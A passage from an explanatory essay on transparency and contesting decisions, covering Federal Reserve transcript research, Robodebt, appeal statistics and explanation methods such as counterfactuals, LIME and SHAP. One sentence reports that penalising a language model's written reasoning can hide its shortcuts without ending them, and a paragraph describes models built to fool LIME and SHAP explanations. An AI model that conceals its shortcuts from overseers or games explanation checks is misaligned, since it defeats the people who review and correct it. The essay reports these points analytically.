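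where y_it is some feature of member i's speech at meeting t, such as the count of numbers. The term α_i captures the member's usual habits, δ_t captures whatever affected everybody at that meeting, and ε_it is the remaining variation. E_it is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and T_t is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The figure of interest is φ, the change in the effect of each year of experience once members knew that transcripts would come out.

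For numbers spoken in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. A newcomer therefore added about 4.2 more numbers than a colleague with twenty more years of experience, compared with an average of 8.3 before the change. Newcomers also covered topics that their colleagues did not, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy debate, however, they made 34 per cent fewer statements and asked 52 per cent fewer questions relative to the veterans, measured against the earlier averages. They also kept to a narrower set of topics, and the estimated probability that they would go along with Greenspan rose by 3.5 per cent.

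To compare the two effects, the researchers measured influence, meaning how much a member's topics reappeared in what others said later. After 1993, newcomers' influence across meetings rose relative to veterans, by 1 to 6 per cent on the whole committee and by 2 to 12 per cent on Greenspan, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speeches. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved.

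The evidence for each half of this result has a weak point. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's hand-coded record of disagreement instead of their own estimate from topics, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant. They also ran the analysis on a false date, October 1990, when nothing had happened. The estimate for newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 per cent, close to the real estimate of 48.1 per cent, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The influence measure is also limited, because colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything true from it.

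### Less disagreement, better advice?

Fewer objections are a loss only if the objections were worth hearing. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to find out whether they were, using a much longer record of 347 meetings and 5,570 individual recommendations between 1970 and 2008. They too found that disagreement fell after 1993, by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29 per cent, and by about 4 points among regional presidents.

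They then built a model in which each member has a bias towards high or low rates, some private information about the economy and a wish to look competent. They used members' behaviour under secrecy and under publication to estimate how often each would recommend the right policy. Publication improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, with a gain overall. This gain came mainly from members suppressing their biases to look competent and impartial. On this account, some of the lost disagreement came from bias and was not useful to the committee.

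The details do not match Prat's theory well. Members, especially the presidents, tended to contradict what outsiders expected instead of going along with it, and publication strengthened this tendency. Iaryczower and colleagues also doubt that extra effort explains much, because members have large staffs to prepare their material. But their own result depends on the model, because nobody observed which recommendations were correct and they inferred it from patterns in what members recommended.

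Who was likely to read the remarks also mattered. The presidents' positions clearly followed unemployment in their own regions only after 1993. When regional unemployment was high compared with the national rate, they leaned towards lower interest rates. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that wider differences between regions increase policy errors when members know their remarks will become public, but have no effect when members expect secrecy.

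Another possibility is that members argued as much as before, but somewhere else. Swank and colleagues predict that a committee forced to deliberate in public will meet privately beforehand and then present a united front. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described Greenspan visiting the governors before meetings. Later, the governors talked on the Monday before, without the regional presidents, in what he called "a much truer give-and-take". Spoken disagreement among governors fell from 17 instances to 5, a steeper drop than among the presidents. This fits the prediction, but does not prove that publication caused the private talks. Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they left the governors out, so private talks among governors cannot explain the whole change. Still, someone who read only the transcripts could wrongly conclude that a debate had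 ended when it had moved elsewhere. Similarly, penalising a language model's written reasoning during training can hide its shortcuts without ending them.

The Bank of England has adopted a compromise. Its rate-setting committee meets for two days, debating freely on the first and mostly reading prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues think this keeps most of the discipline and avoids most of the conformity. It is close to what Mansbridge calls transparency in rationale, and each member answers individually for a position. Outsiders cannot check whether the reasons members read out on the second day were the ones that persuaded them on the first.

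### Whether people accept the decision

Public bodies also open their meetings hoping that people will accept the outcome. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, tested this by giving participants short accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. In some accounts the representatives decided behind closed doors, in others they did so but carefully justified the decision afterwards, and in others they opened the process itself. Both opening the process and justifying a private decision could raise acceptance of the procedure. Opening the process raised it more than justification did only when the representatives behaved much as theorists of deliberation would like, listening to one another and arguing on the merits.

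That is a demanding condition, since many real meetings involve bargaining and impatience. De Fine Licht's earlier experiment on setting priorities in health care, *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), found that transparency could even reduce perceived legitimacy. Later work suggests that procedures matter less than either side hopes. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments and found that liking the outcome was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted it.

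These studies support Mansbridge's view that published reasons can largely substitute for an open meeting, but only in winning acceptance. The Federal Reserve research concerns whether members brought better information or gave better advice, and an institution could do well on that and badly on acceptance, or the reverse. Participants who read a careful justification in an experiment cannot check whether it is true, so a plausible invention would presumably have won just as much acceptance.

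## How a decision is contested, from notice to remedy

Some people reject a decision however carefully the decider justifies it, and want somebody to change it. A person in that position has to learn of the decision, get the reasons and the evidence, find a forum that will hear her, meet its standard and obtain a remedy. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts the ways this can fail into five types:

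- Opacity. She does not know why the decision went against her.
- Explanation without evidence. She has a reason but cannot check it.
- Evidence without a forum. She can show a mistake, but nobody has to listen.
- Forum without standards. She can appeal, but the reviewers may decide as they please.
- Standards without remedies. She wins and nothing changes.

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity and neglected the rest. The list also omits an earlier problem, which is that some people never learn a decision was made.

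### Notice and reasons

Notice has to come from the decider, who may be the only party that knows about the decision, and it can fail badly. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. The agency sent its questions to online accounts that many people had stopped using when their benefits ended, and counted silence against them. When it later reviewed some 22,000 accusations that the software had generated without human involvement, it found 93 per cent of them wrong. Stewart counts the resulting $20 million settlement as a success for the claimants, but by then the state had taken wages and tax refunds from many of them.

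Someone may also receive a decision without learning that a computer helped to make it. Lawfare therefore recommends that government agencies tell each person about the automated process and what she would have to present to contest the result. It also recommends that agencies notify the public before adopting a system, so that advocates can object before it harms large numbers of people. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes people who received a decision but too little information about how to appeal, and online platforms that offered no review.

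The decider also gives reasons, which a challenger can dispute in two ways. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. She can dispute the fact, if the bank has her debts wrong, or the norm, by arguing that a principle of fair lending should override the bank's policy. A reason like "insufficient credit history" is too vague for either argument. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that even a precise account of how the model reached its output would leave the dispute over the norm open.

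### Evidence, and the records behind it

According to Stewart, evidence lets a challenger verify the data, compare her treatment with other people's, and test how the system responds to a changed input. A case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, involved the last two. A rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that the company's software had been turning away older applicants, and the company paid $365,000 in 2023. The applicant had found strong evidence of age discrimination without seeing any code. Stewart would like people to have a right to query a model in this way.

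Most of the other evidence is in the decider's hands, and is available only if the decider kept it. For the refused loan, the bank would need to keep:

- the applicant's data as the model received them, and where each item came from;
- the score, the threshold and the exact version of the model, including its weights;
- the lending rule that the bank applied, and who had the authority to apply it;
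- what any member of staff saw, changed or approved, and when;
- the notice to the applicant and her replies.

The Lawfare article insists on keeping the model version because a system must give the same output for the same inputs when someone challenges it. A bank that replaces its model every month and discards the old one cannot show how it arrived at 0.73. Stewart proposes counting a missing version against the organisation, much as courts may hold the loss of evidence against a party that had a duty to preserve it.

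Official record formats can leave out much of this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms that restrict a post must give the user a statement of reasons and file a version in a public database. *Record Sufficiency* proposes ten questions that a record should cover, and finds that the database's format covers four fully, two partly and four not at all. The four it omits include whether anyone could re-derive the decision and how to challenge it, although the user's own copy must explain the options for redress. Of 25 real statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the post fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which the author checked.

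A fuller form would not guarantee a true record. *Record Sufficiency* shows that a false record can pass every automatic check, and cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some said colleagues had adjusted or falsified records. A challenger therefore benefits from evidence that the decider does not control, such as her own payslips or a statement from another lender.

### Evidence and success in 168 cases

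Stewart also tried to find out whether challengers with evidence win more often, using 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Most of the disputes were American, and they concerned jobs, housing, credit, health care, policing, benefits and online platforms. They were drawn from legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and campaign groups' lists.

Stewart coded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access meant outputs or general patterns. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

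| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, and those with none won 1 of 11. In that one case, public outcry made California reverse a mass lockout of benefit claimants. Good explanations made no visible difference, since the four groups of challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

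The gap is very large, but it does not show that evidence causes claims to succeed. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, so many hopeless cases never reach a court. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks promising. Government agencies had access to evidence in every resolved case they brought, but they can demand documents and choose which cases to pursue. If strong claims are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, the table would look much the same even if no document had ever changed a verdict. Stewart accepts this and calls the findings diagnostic.

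The coding makes the gap even harder to interpret. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and made the same judgment about access in 47. This shows consistency, but an independent coder might have applied the categories differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim and no access if their complaint stayed general. Specific claims are presumably more likely to win with or without access, so this rule probably accounts for some of the gap. Stewart's discussion also counts failed claims against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as cases with access, while the appendix marks them as having none. By the appendix, challengers without access won 1 case in 14.

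Some of those failures also had little to do with evidence, because the people involved seem to have lacked a forum. Three involved ride-hailing drivers whose contracts sent them to private arbitration, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action.

Stewart codes all six cases against online platforms as having full access, and all six failed. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Legal immunity can defeat a well-supported claim, but these cases are weak evidence of that. Courts dismissed them on the complaint alone, before plaintiffs would normally obtain internal documents, so "full access" overstates what the plaintiffs had. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court did not rely on Section 230 and held instead that the plaintiffs' allegations did not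 amount to aiding a terrorist attack.

### Forums and standards

A challenge may go to the decision-maker's own complaints desk, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Each takes time and often money. According to Lawfare, people on low incomes can rarely afford a lawyer and may have to miss work or leave someone without care. The system's operator may also deny responsibility, withhold information or delay. Diakopoulos suggests that unions and campaign groups can sustain a challenge that would exhaust an individual.

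Legislators can make the route more or less definite. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify schemes along two axes. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard announces a right to contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The other axis is whether the law only sets up a process or also establishes the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. They illustrate the resulting archetypes with four existing schemes:

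| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US takedown notices for online copyright | US credit card billing disputes |
| Standard | EU right to contest automated decisions | EU right to have search results removed |

The credit card scheme is the easiest to use. A customer who finds a charge for goods that never arrived has 60 days to write to the card issuer. The issuer must settle the matter within two billing cycles and may not collect the disputed sum in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. The EU right to contest an automated decision is vaguer, so a bank could have considerable freedom to design the process for appealing its own decisions. But a detailed rule suits billing errors because they are all fairly similar, and it might not suit disputes over refused loans or lost jobs.

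The standard of review determines what a challenger has to prove. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses administrative law's distinction between merits review and judicial review. In merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy to decide whether the decision was right, while in judicial review a court considers only whether the process was lawful. A claimant with strong medical evidence may therefore lose in court if the agency followed the correct procedure.

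Software can also replace the legal standard without anyone intending it. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity" and a program considers ten factors, staff may come to treat those ten as the definition. The Lawfare article proposes letting claimants present anything relevant to the legal test, including facts that the program ignores. Stewart instead objects that platforms' reviewers publish no standards or precedents, so a user cannot know what would count as a good argument.

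A successful challenge should lead to a correction. Stewart's example of failure is a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. A decision-maker can also correct one person's case but go on treating everyone else as before, as the Australian government did for more than two years.

### Robodebt

In 2016 Australia's benefits agency began sending automated demands for money under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in the tax office's records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

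Take an invented claimant who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. He then lost his job and drew A$550 a fortnight in benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The agency would calculate:

- assumed income per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- assumed overpayment per fortnight: (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450
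- debt: 450 × 13 = A$5,850

He owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year rarely do.

Anyone can check that calculation by hand. The early letters explained the method poorly, but by 2017 journalists, the national ombudsman and a Senate committee had all discussed it. The scheme continued because the fault was in using an annual average at all. Australian law based each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of fortnightly earnings. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014.

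The agency also reversed the burden of proof. Its staff had previously asked employers for payroll records, but now claimants had to find their own payslips, which could be several years old. If they couldn't, the agency used the average. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. Under that rule the agency would have lost most of these cases, because it did not know what people had earned each fortnight.

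Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled several times that income averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to a higher level, which would have produced a public ruling, but it chose not to and kept averaging other people's incomes. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero. That November, in Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later promised refunds of A$721 million, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

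Stewart's data include Robodebt as a single success with full access to evidence, dated 2023. That fairly describes how it ended, but leaves out the years in which people won their own appeals and nothing changed for anyone else. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Such a register would have made Carney's rulings known to other claimants and their lawyers. The government already knew about the rulings, so the pressure on it to act would have had to come from publicity.

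### What appeal rates can reveal

Agencies and insurers often publish how many people appeal and how many win. One example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. According to the research organisation KFF, its insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the ones they reconsidered.

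It is tempting to conclude that about four-fifths of refusals were wrong. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, made a similar inference about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It alleged that the program had a 90 per cent error rate because more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. If a is the share of refusals appealed, r the share of appeals that succeed and u the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, then the overall share of wrong refusals is

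w = a·r + (1 − a)·u.

With KFF's figures, w = 0.096 + 0.883u. The share of refusals that were wrong, w, would be about 10 per cent if every unappealed refusal was correct and about 98 per cent if every one was wrong. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow this range. Even the lower figure assumes that each reversal corrected a mistake, but some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time.

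To estimate u, somebody has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did something close to this in a 2022 report. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refusals from June 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The year and the test differ from KFF's, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but 13 per cent is far below KFF's 82, though it still represents a lot of people. A high reversal rate mostly shows that appealing is worth the trouble, and perhaps that insurers could have settled many cases sooner.

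Appeals against platform moderation cover an even smaller share of decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Platforms report billions of moderation decisions a year to the Commission's database. Users presumably bring the disputes they feel most strongly about, so the 52 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary removals.

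Low appeal rates are ambiguous. People may not appeal because they agree with the decision, because they are ill, or because they never understood that they could. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, equal to 4 per cent of the people with active credit, and argues from this that a right to challenge would not overwhelm companies. That may be right about workload, but the figure does not show that the other 96 per cent have accurate files. The Lawfare piece advises agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system. A low rate should reassure them only if they have also checked some cases that nobody challenged.

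### Whether explanations discourage appeals

The explanation itself may affect who appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of the process (how the AI worked), another read an explanation of the outcome (how it had reached its recommendation), and a third read no explanation. The press release announcing the results, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, November 2026), gives average answers on seven-point scales. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the process explanation and 4.33 with the outcome explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

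The researchers present this as good news for courts, and they may be right. A person who drops a hopeless appeal saves money and worry. But if the ruling was wrong, a person who drops her appeal because of the same explanation loses a remedy. The announcement doesn't separate the results for correct and mistaken rulings, so we can't tell from it which appeals people would give up. The results are also based on what people said they would do about an imaginary case.

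The feeling that the court had shown respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanation and trust. This gives some cause for concern, because a court can explain a mistaken ruling as respectfully as a correct one. An effect that works mainly through respect would probably discourage justified appeals as well as unjustified ones.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested more directly whether explanations help people trust a predictive policing system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. No type of explanation improved this in either of two experiments, though a hybrid explanation made people feel more trust in one of them. The participants were using the system, not subject to its decisions, so the result may not carry over to appeals.

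A better test would give people both correct and mistaken decisions, vary the explanation, and count how many of each they challenged. It could also vary whether the explanation came with the person's own data and clear instructions for appealing. Until someone runs such a test, an insurer that sees appeals fall after rewriting its refusal letters cannot tell whether patients now understand its decisions or have stopped questioning them.

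## Explanations computed without opening the model

How a decider produces an explanation affects whether it helps someone challenge the decision. A bank with a complex model can use a second program to generate explanations automatically, by feeding altered data into the model and recording how the output changes. Many such programs don't use the model's weights, which suits a decider who wants to answer applicants without letting them inspect anything.

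### The smallest change that would have won the loan

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, now a standard method, which state the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the output. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

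To find a counterfactual, a program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's data, f is the model, y′ is the output she wanted, and x′ is the altered data the program searches for. The first term penalises an x′ whose output differs from y′, and the second penalises distance from her real data. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the output is close enough to y′. Training a model works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the weights instead of the data.

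The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance, since income and years of credit history have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the feature typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Adding up plain gaps instead of squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features, which people can follow more easily.

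They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. With plain squared distance, one student's counterfactual included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the recommended measure, only the exam score changed for white students, but race also changed for black students. The network would have predicted an average grade for one black student if she had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. A counterfactual can therefore show that a decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

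For the refused loan, suppose that the bank's model is

score = σ(0.05 × income in thousands − 4 × debt ratio + 0.2 × years of credit history).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any sum into a probability. (A bank could simply publish a model this small, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.) The applicant earns 40,000, her debt ratio is 0.35, and her file shows two years of credit history. The sum is 2.0 − 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73. To reach 0.80 she needs a sum of about 1.386, so she is 0.386 short. She could make that up in three ways, shown here with invented figures for how much the bank's customers vary:

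| Feature changed | From | To | Typical variation (MAD) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 47.7 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Debt ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.97 |

Income has the shortest distance, so the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned about 47,700.

Another common method estimates how much each fact mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs them through the complex model f, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches f near the person, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. For the loan applicant, LIME should find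 that each extra thousand of income adds about 1 percentage point to her score, each extra year of credit history adds about 4, and each extra 0.1 on her debt ratio takes off about 8. Developers can use such results to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". They also warned that if a model is very irregular even near the person, there may be no simple model that matches it there.

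### A wrong record and a rival model

Suppose the applicant actually has four years of credit history and the file is wrong. With the right figure, the sum is 1.4 and the score is 0.802, so the bank should have lent her the money. The counterfactual about her income was true of the model, but it would have led her to look for a better-paid job when she had grounds to have the decision reversed.

If the bank had told her that she needed 3.9 years of credit history, she would have noticed the mistake at once. Whether it tells her this depends on its other customers. If their credit histories typically varied by three years instead of two, the distance for that feature would fall to 0.64, and the program would choose it over income. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people find wrong data, because an applicant without one may have to check tens of thousands of items. But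 a counterfactual helps with this only when it happens to mention the wrong item.

No counterfactual from this model can reveal that the refusal also depends on the bank's choice of model. Suppose a second model, with weights of 0.07, −4 and 0.1, predicts repayment just as accurately across the bank's past borrowers. It gives the applicant a sum of 1.6 and a score of 0.83, so she would have passed even with the mistake in her file. The existence of equally good models that disagree about the same person is called predictive multiplicity. The bank may have had no particular reason for choosing the model that refused her.

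### What would show that the refusal was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decider's own standards. They call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the decider cares about, so a bank should lend to people who will repay and refuse those who won't. Because nobody knows in advance who will repay, they also call a decision epistemically correct if the person's true features warrant it, given the risk the decider has chosen to accept. In the notation used earlier, that means lending if p(x) > τ. The bank actually lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, using its own estimate p̂ and its record x̃ of the person's features.

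An applicant can contest a decision that fails one of these standards. Below them, Freiesleben and colleagues put two weaker findings, which concern people similar to her:

| Level | What it means for the loan | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted a loan | A wrong record, or equally good models that disagree |
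| "Somewhere" contestability | The bank's rule gives a wrong decision for her or someone like her | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimate is off for her or someone like her | A LIME result that conflicts with common sense |

They argue that standard explanations reach only the lower two levels. One of their examples uses a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Requests this similar should surely get the same answer, and it is odd that asking for more would help, so one of the two decisions is wrong. The example doesn't show which one, and the mistake may be the approval.

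Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. It refuses someone whose true chance is 0.2, but its model would approve someone almost identical whose true chance is 0.26. The approval shows that the model is faulty, but the refusal was still correct. LIME supports even weaker conclusions, because the model's estimate can rise where it should fall without changing any decision. The proofs of these limits make the generous assumption that the applicant's common sense is correct. It is often wrong, for example when a lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

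Their German model was poor. It was right 68 per cent of the time, whereas approving everybody would have been right for 70 per cent of the records. Better models presumably produce fewer such oddities, but the logical point still holds. Huang and Grote also count evidence as useful if it shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. The extra 38 marks might well meet that standard.

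Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The most straightforward is evidence that the applicant's record is wrong. If she proves that she has four years of credit history and the model then gives 0.802, the bank can refuse her only by doubting the model it relies on. But the correction has to raise her score over the threshold. With three years she would have scored 0.77 and still failed, so someone must run the model again with the right figure.

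Predictive multiplicity is the second kind. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 40 of them would approve her while 60 would not. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 models have it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It gives the chance of error before anyone picks a model, not the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If the right answer is to refuse her, the 40 models that would approve her are the mistaken ones. Disagreement on this scale seems a good reason for a person to look at her case again, but a much less certain reason to reverse the decision. The bank would also need to choose the 100 models without looking at her data, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, or it could pick ones that agree with its decision.

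The third kind is evidence about something the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce her drafts, and the loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. The bank has no model of how much such a contract matters, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it raises her chance of repaying by enough to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but for a count of mistakes this is guaranteed only when the decision threshold is one half.

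Suppose 100 applicants each have a 90 per cent chance of repaying. At a threshold of 0.80 the bank lends to them all, and 10 default. Then new evidence separates 60 who are certain to repay from 40 with a 75 per cent chance. The bank now refuses those 40, although 30 of them would have repaid, and its mistakes rise from 10 to 30. It is still better off if a default costs four times what a good loan earns, as a threshold of 0.80 implies. So a bank has reason to want more evidence about every applicant, even though that evidence can lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

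### Whether deciders keep to their own standards

All this evidence is useful only if the bank wants to follow its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it does, partly because most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court. They acknowledge that the two sides' interests conflict in many real settings, and leave those cases for later work.

A bank has some reason to reverse a mistaken refusal, since it has lost a good customer, but reviews cost money. If a sound loan earned the bank 500 and a review cost 100, reviews would pay for themselves only if at least one in five led to a sound loan. A bank could therefore sincerely want to lend to everyone who would repay and still decide that reviewing refusals was not worth the cost.

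The incentive is weaker still for an agency that saves money by refusing people. Robodebt, for example, continued for more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled against it. But American health insurers reversed most of the refusals that patients appealed, so deciders do sometimes give way. In Stewart's 168 disputes, challengers with evidence usually won, but many of them could turn to a court or regulator. An applicant who can rely only on the bank's goodwill has no such recourse. The premise also looks doubtful wherever admitting one mistake would oblige the decider to reopen thousands of other cases.

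### Choosing the explanation that suits

The organization that makes a decision usually also explains it, and would rather not reverse it. According to Bordt and colleagues, a bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method and settings, the exact shape of the model and, for some methods, the group of people the applicant is compared with.

SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, needs such a comparison group. It takes the gap between the person's output and the group's average output and divides it among the features, using a formula from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. If the model is a weighted sum, each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the group's average. Here are the shares for the refused applicant, calculated on the sum before σ converts it into a probability, with two invented groups:

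| Comparison group | Group averages (income, debt ratio, years) | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 50, 0.30, 8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| New customers | 48, 0.30, 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Compared with all customers, she did badly mainly because of her short credit history, which is the part of her file that contains the mistake. Compared with new customers, she did badly mainly because of her income. Both explanations are correct, so the bank can choose the second without lying.

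For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement, generally more on German credit records than on data about criminal defendants. They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

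*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains some of this disagreement by pointing out that many of the methods compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. A conflict between two methods reveals a fault only if both use the same output, comparison group and way of altering the data. This helps a developer, who can choose the quantity she needs, but an applicant has to accept whichever quantity the bank chose.

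The differences can still be large in lending. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of a credit-risk model, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The system also passed only the top four features to the language model that wrote the explanation, which left out more than a quarter of what SHAP had measured. *XALIGN* (2026) returned to the German credit records and found the methods broadly consistent on several features, including loan size and length, but they did not always agree on whether a given range of values helped or hurt the applicant.

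A regulator could prescribe one explanation method and one comparison group, but the bank would still choose the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used one explanation method to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings differed most between different types of model, such as weighted sums and decision trees. A bank could therefore change its explanations substantially by changing the type of model, while still approving and refusing the same people.

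Suppliers can also cheat outright. As Krishna and colleagues note, Dylan Slack and others showed that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered copies of the data, which often look unlike any real applicant. A supplier can therefore build a model that uses race for realistic inputs and a harmless feature for the rest, and the explanation will show only the harmless feature.

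Counterfactuals are harder to fake, since anyone who can run the model can enter an income of 47,700 and see whether the application passes. The greater danger is that the bank can choose which one to give. It has at least three true counterfactuals to offer this applicant, and only the one about credit history would lead her to find the mistake.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

One response is to let the applicant choose what to test. As Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2014 that consumers be able to enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access and would let each person test a limited set of relevant inputs. Huang and Grote make a similar proposal after examining several kinds of faulty decision that a single counterfactual is likely to miss.

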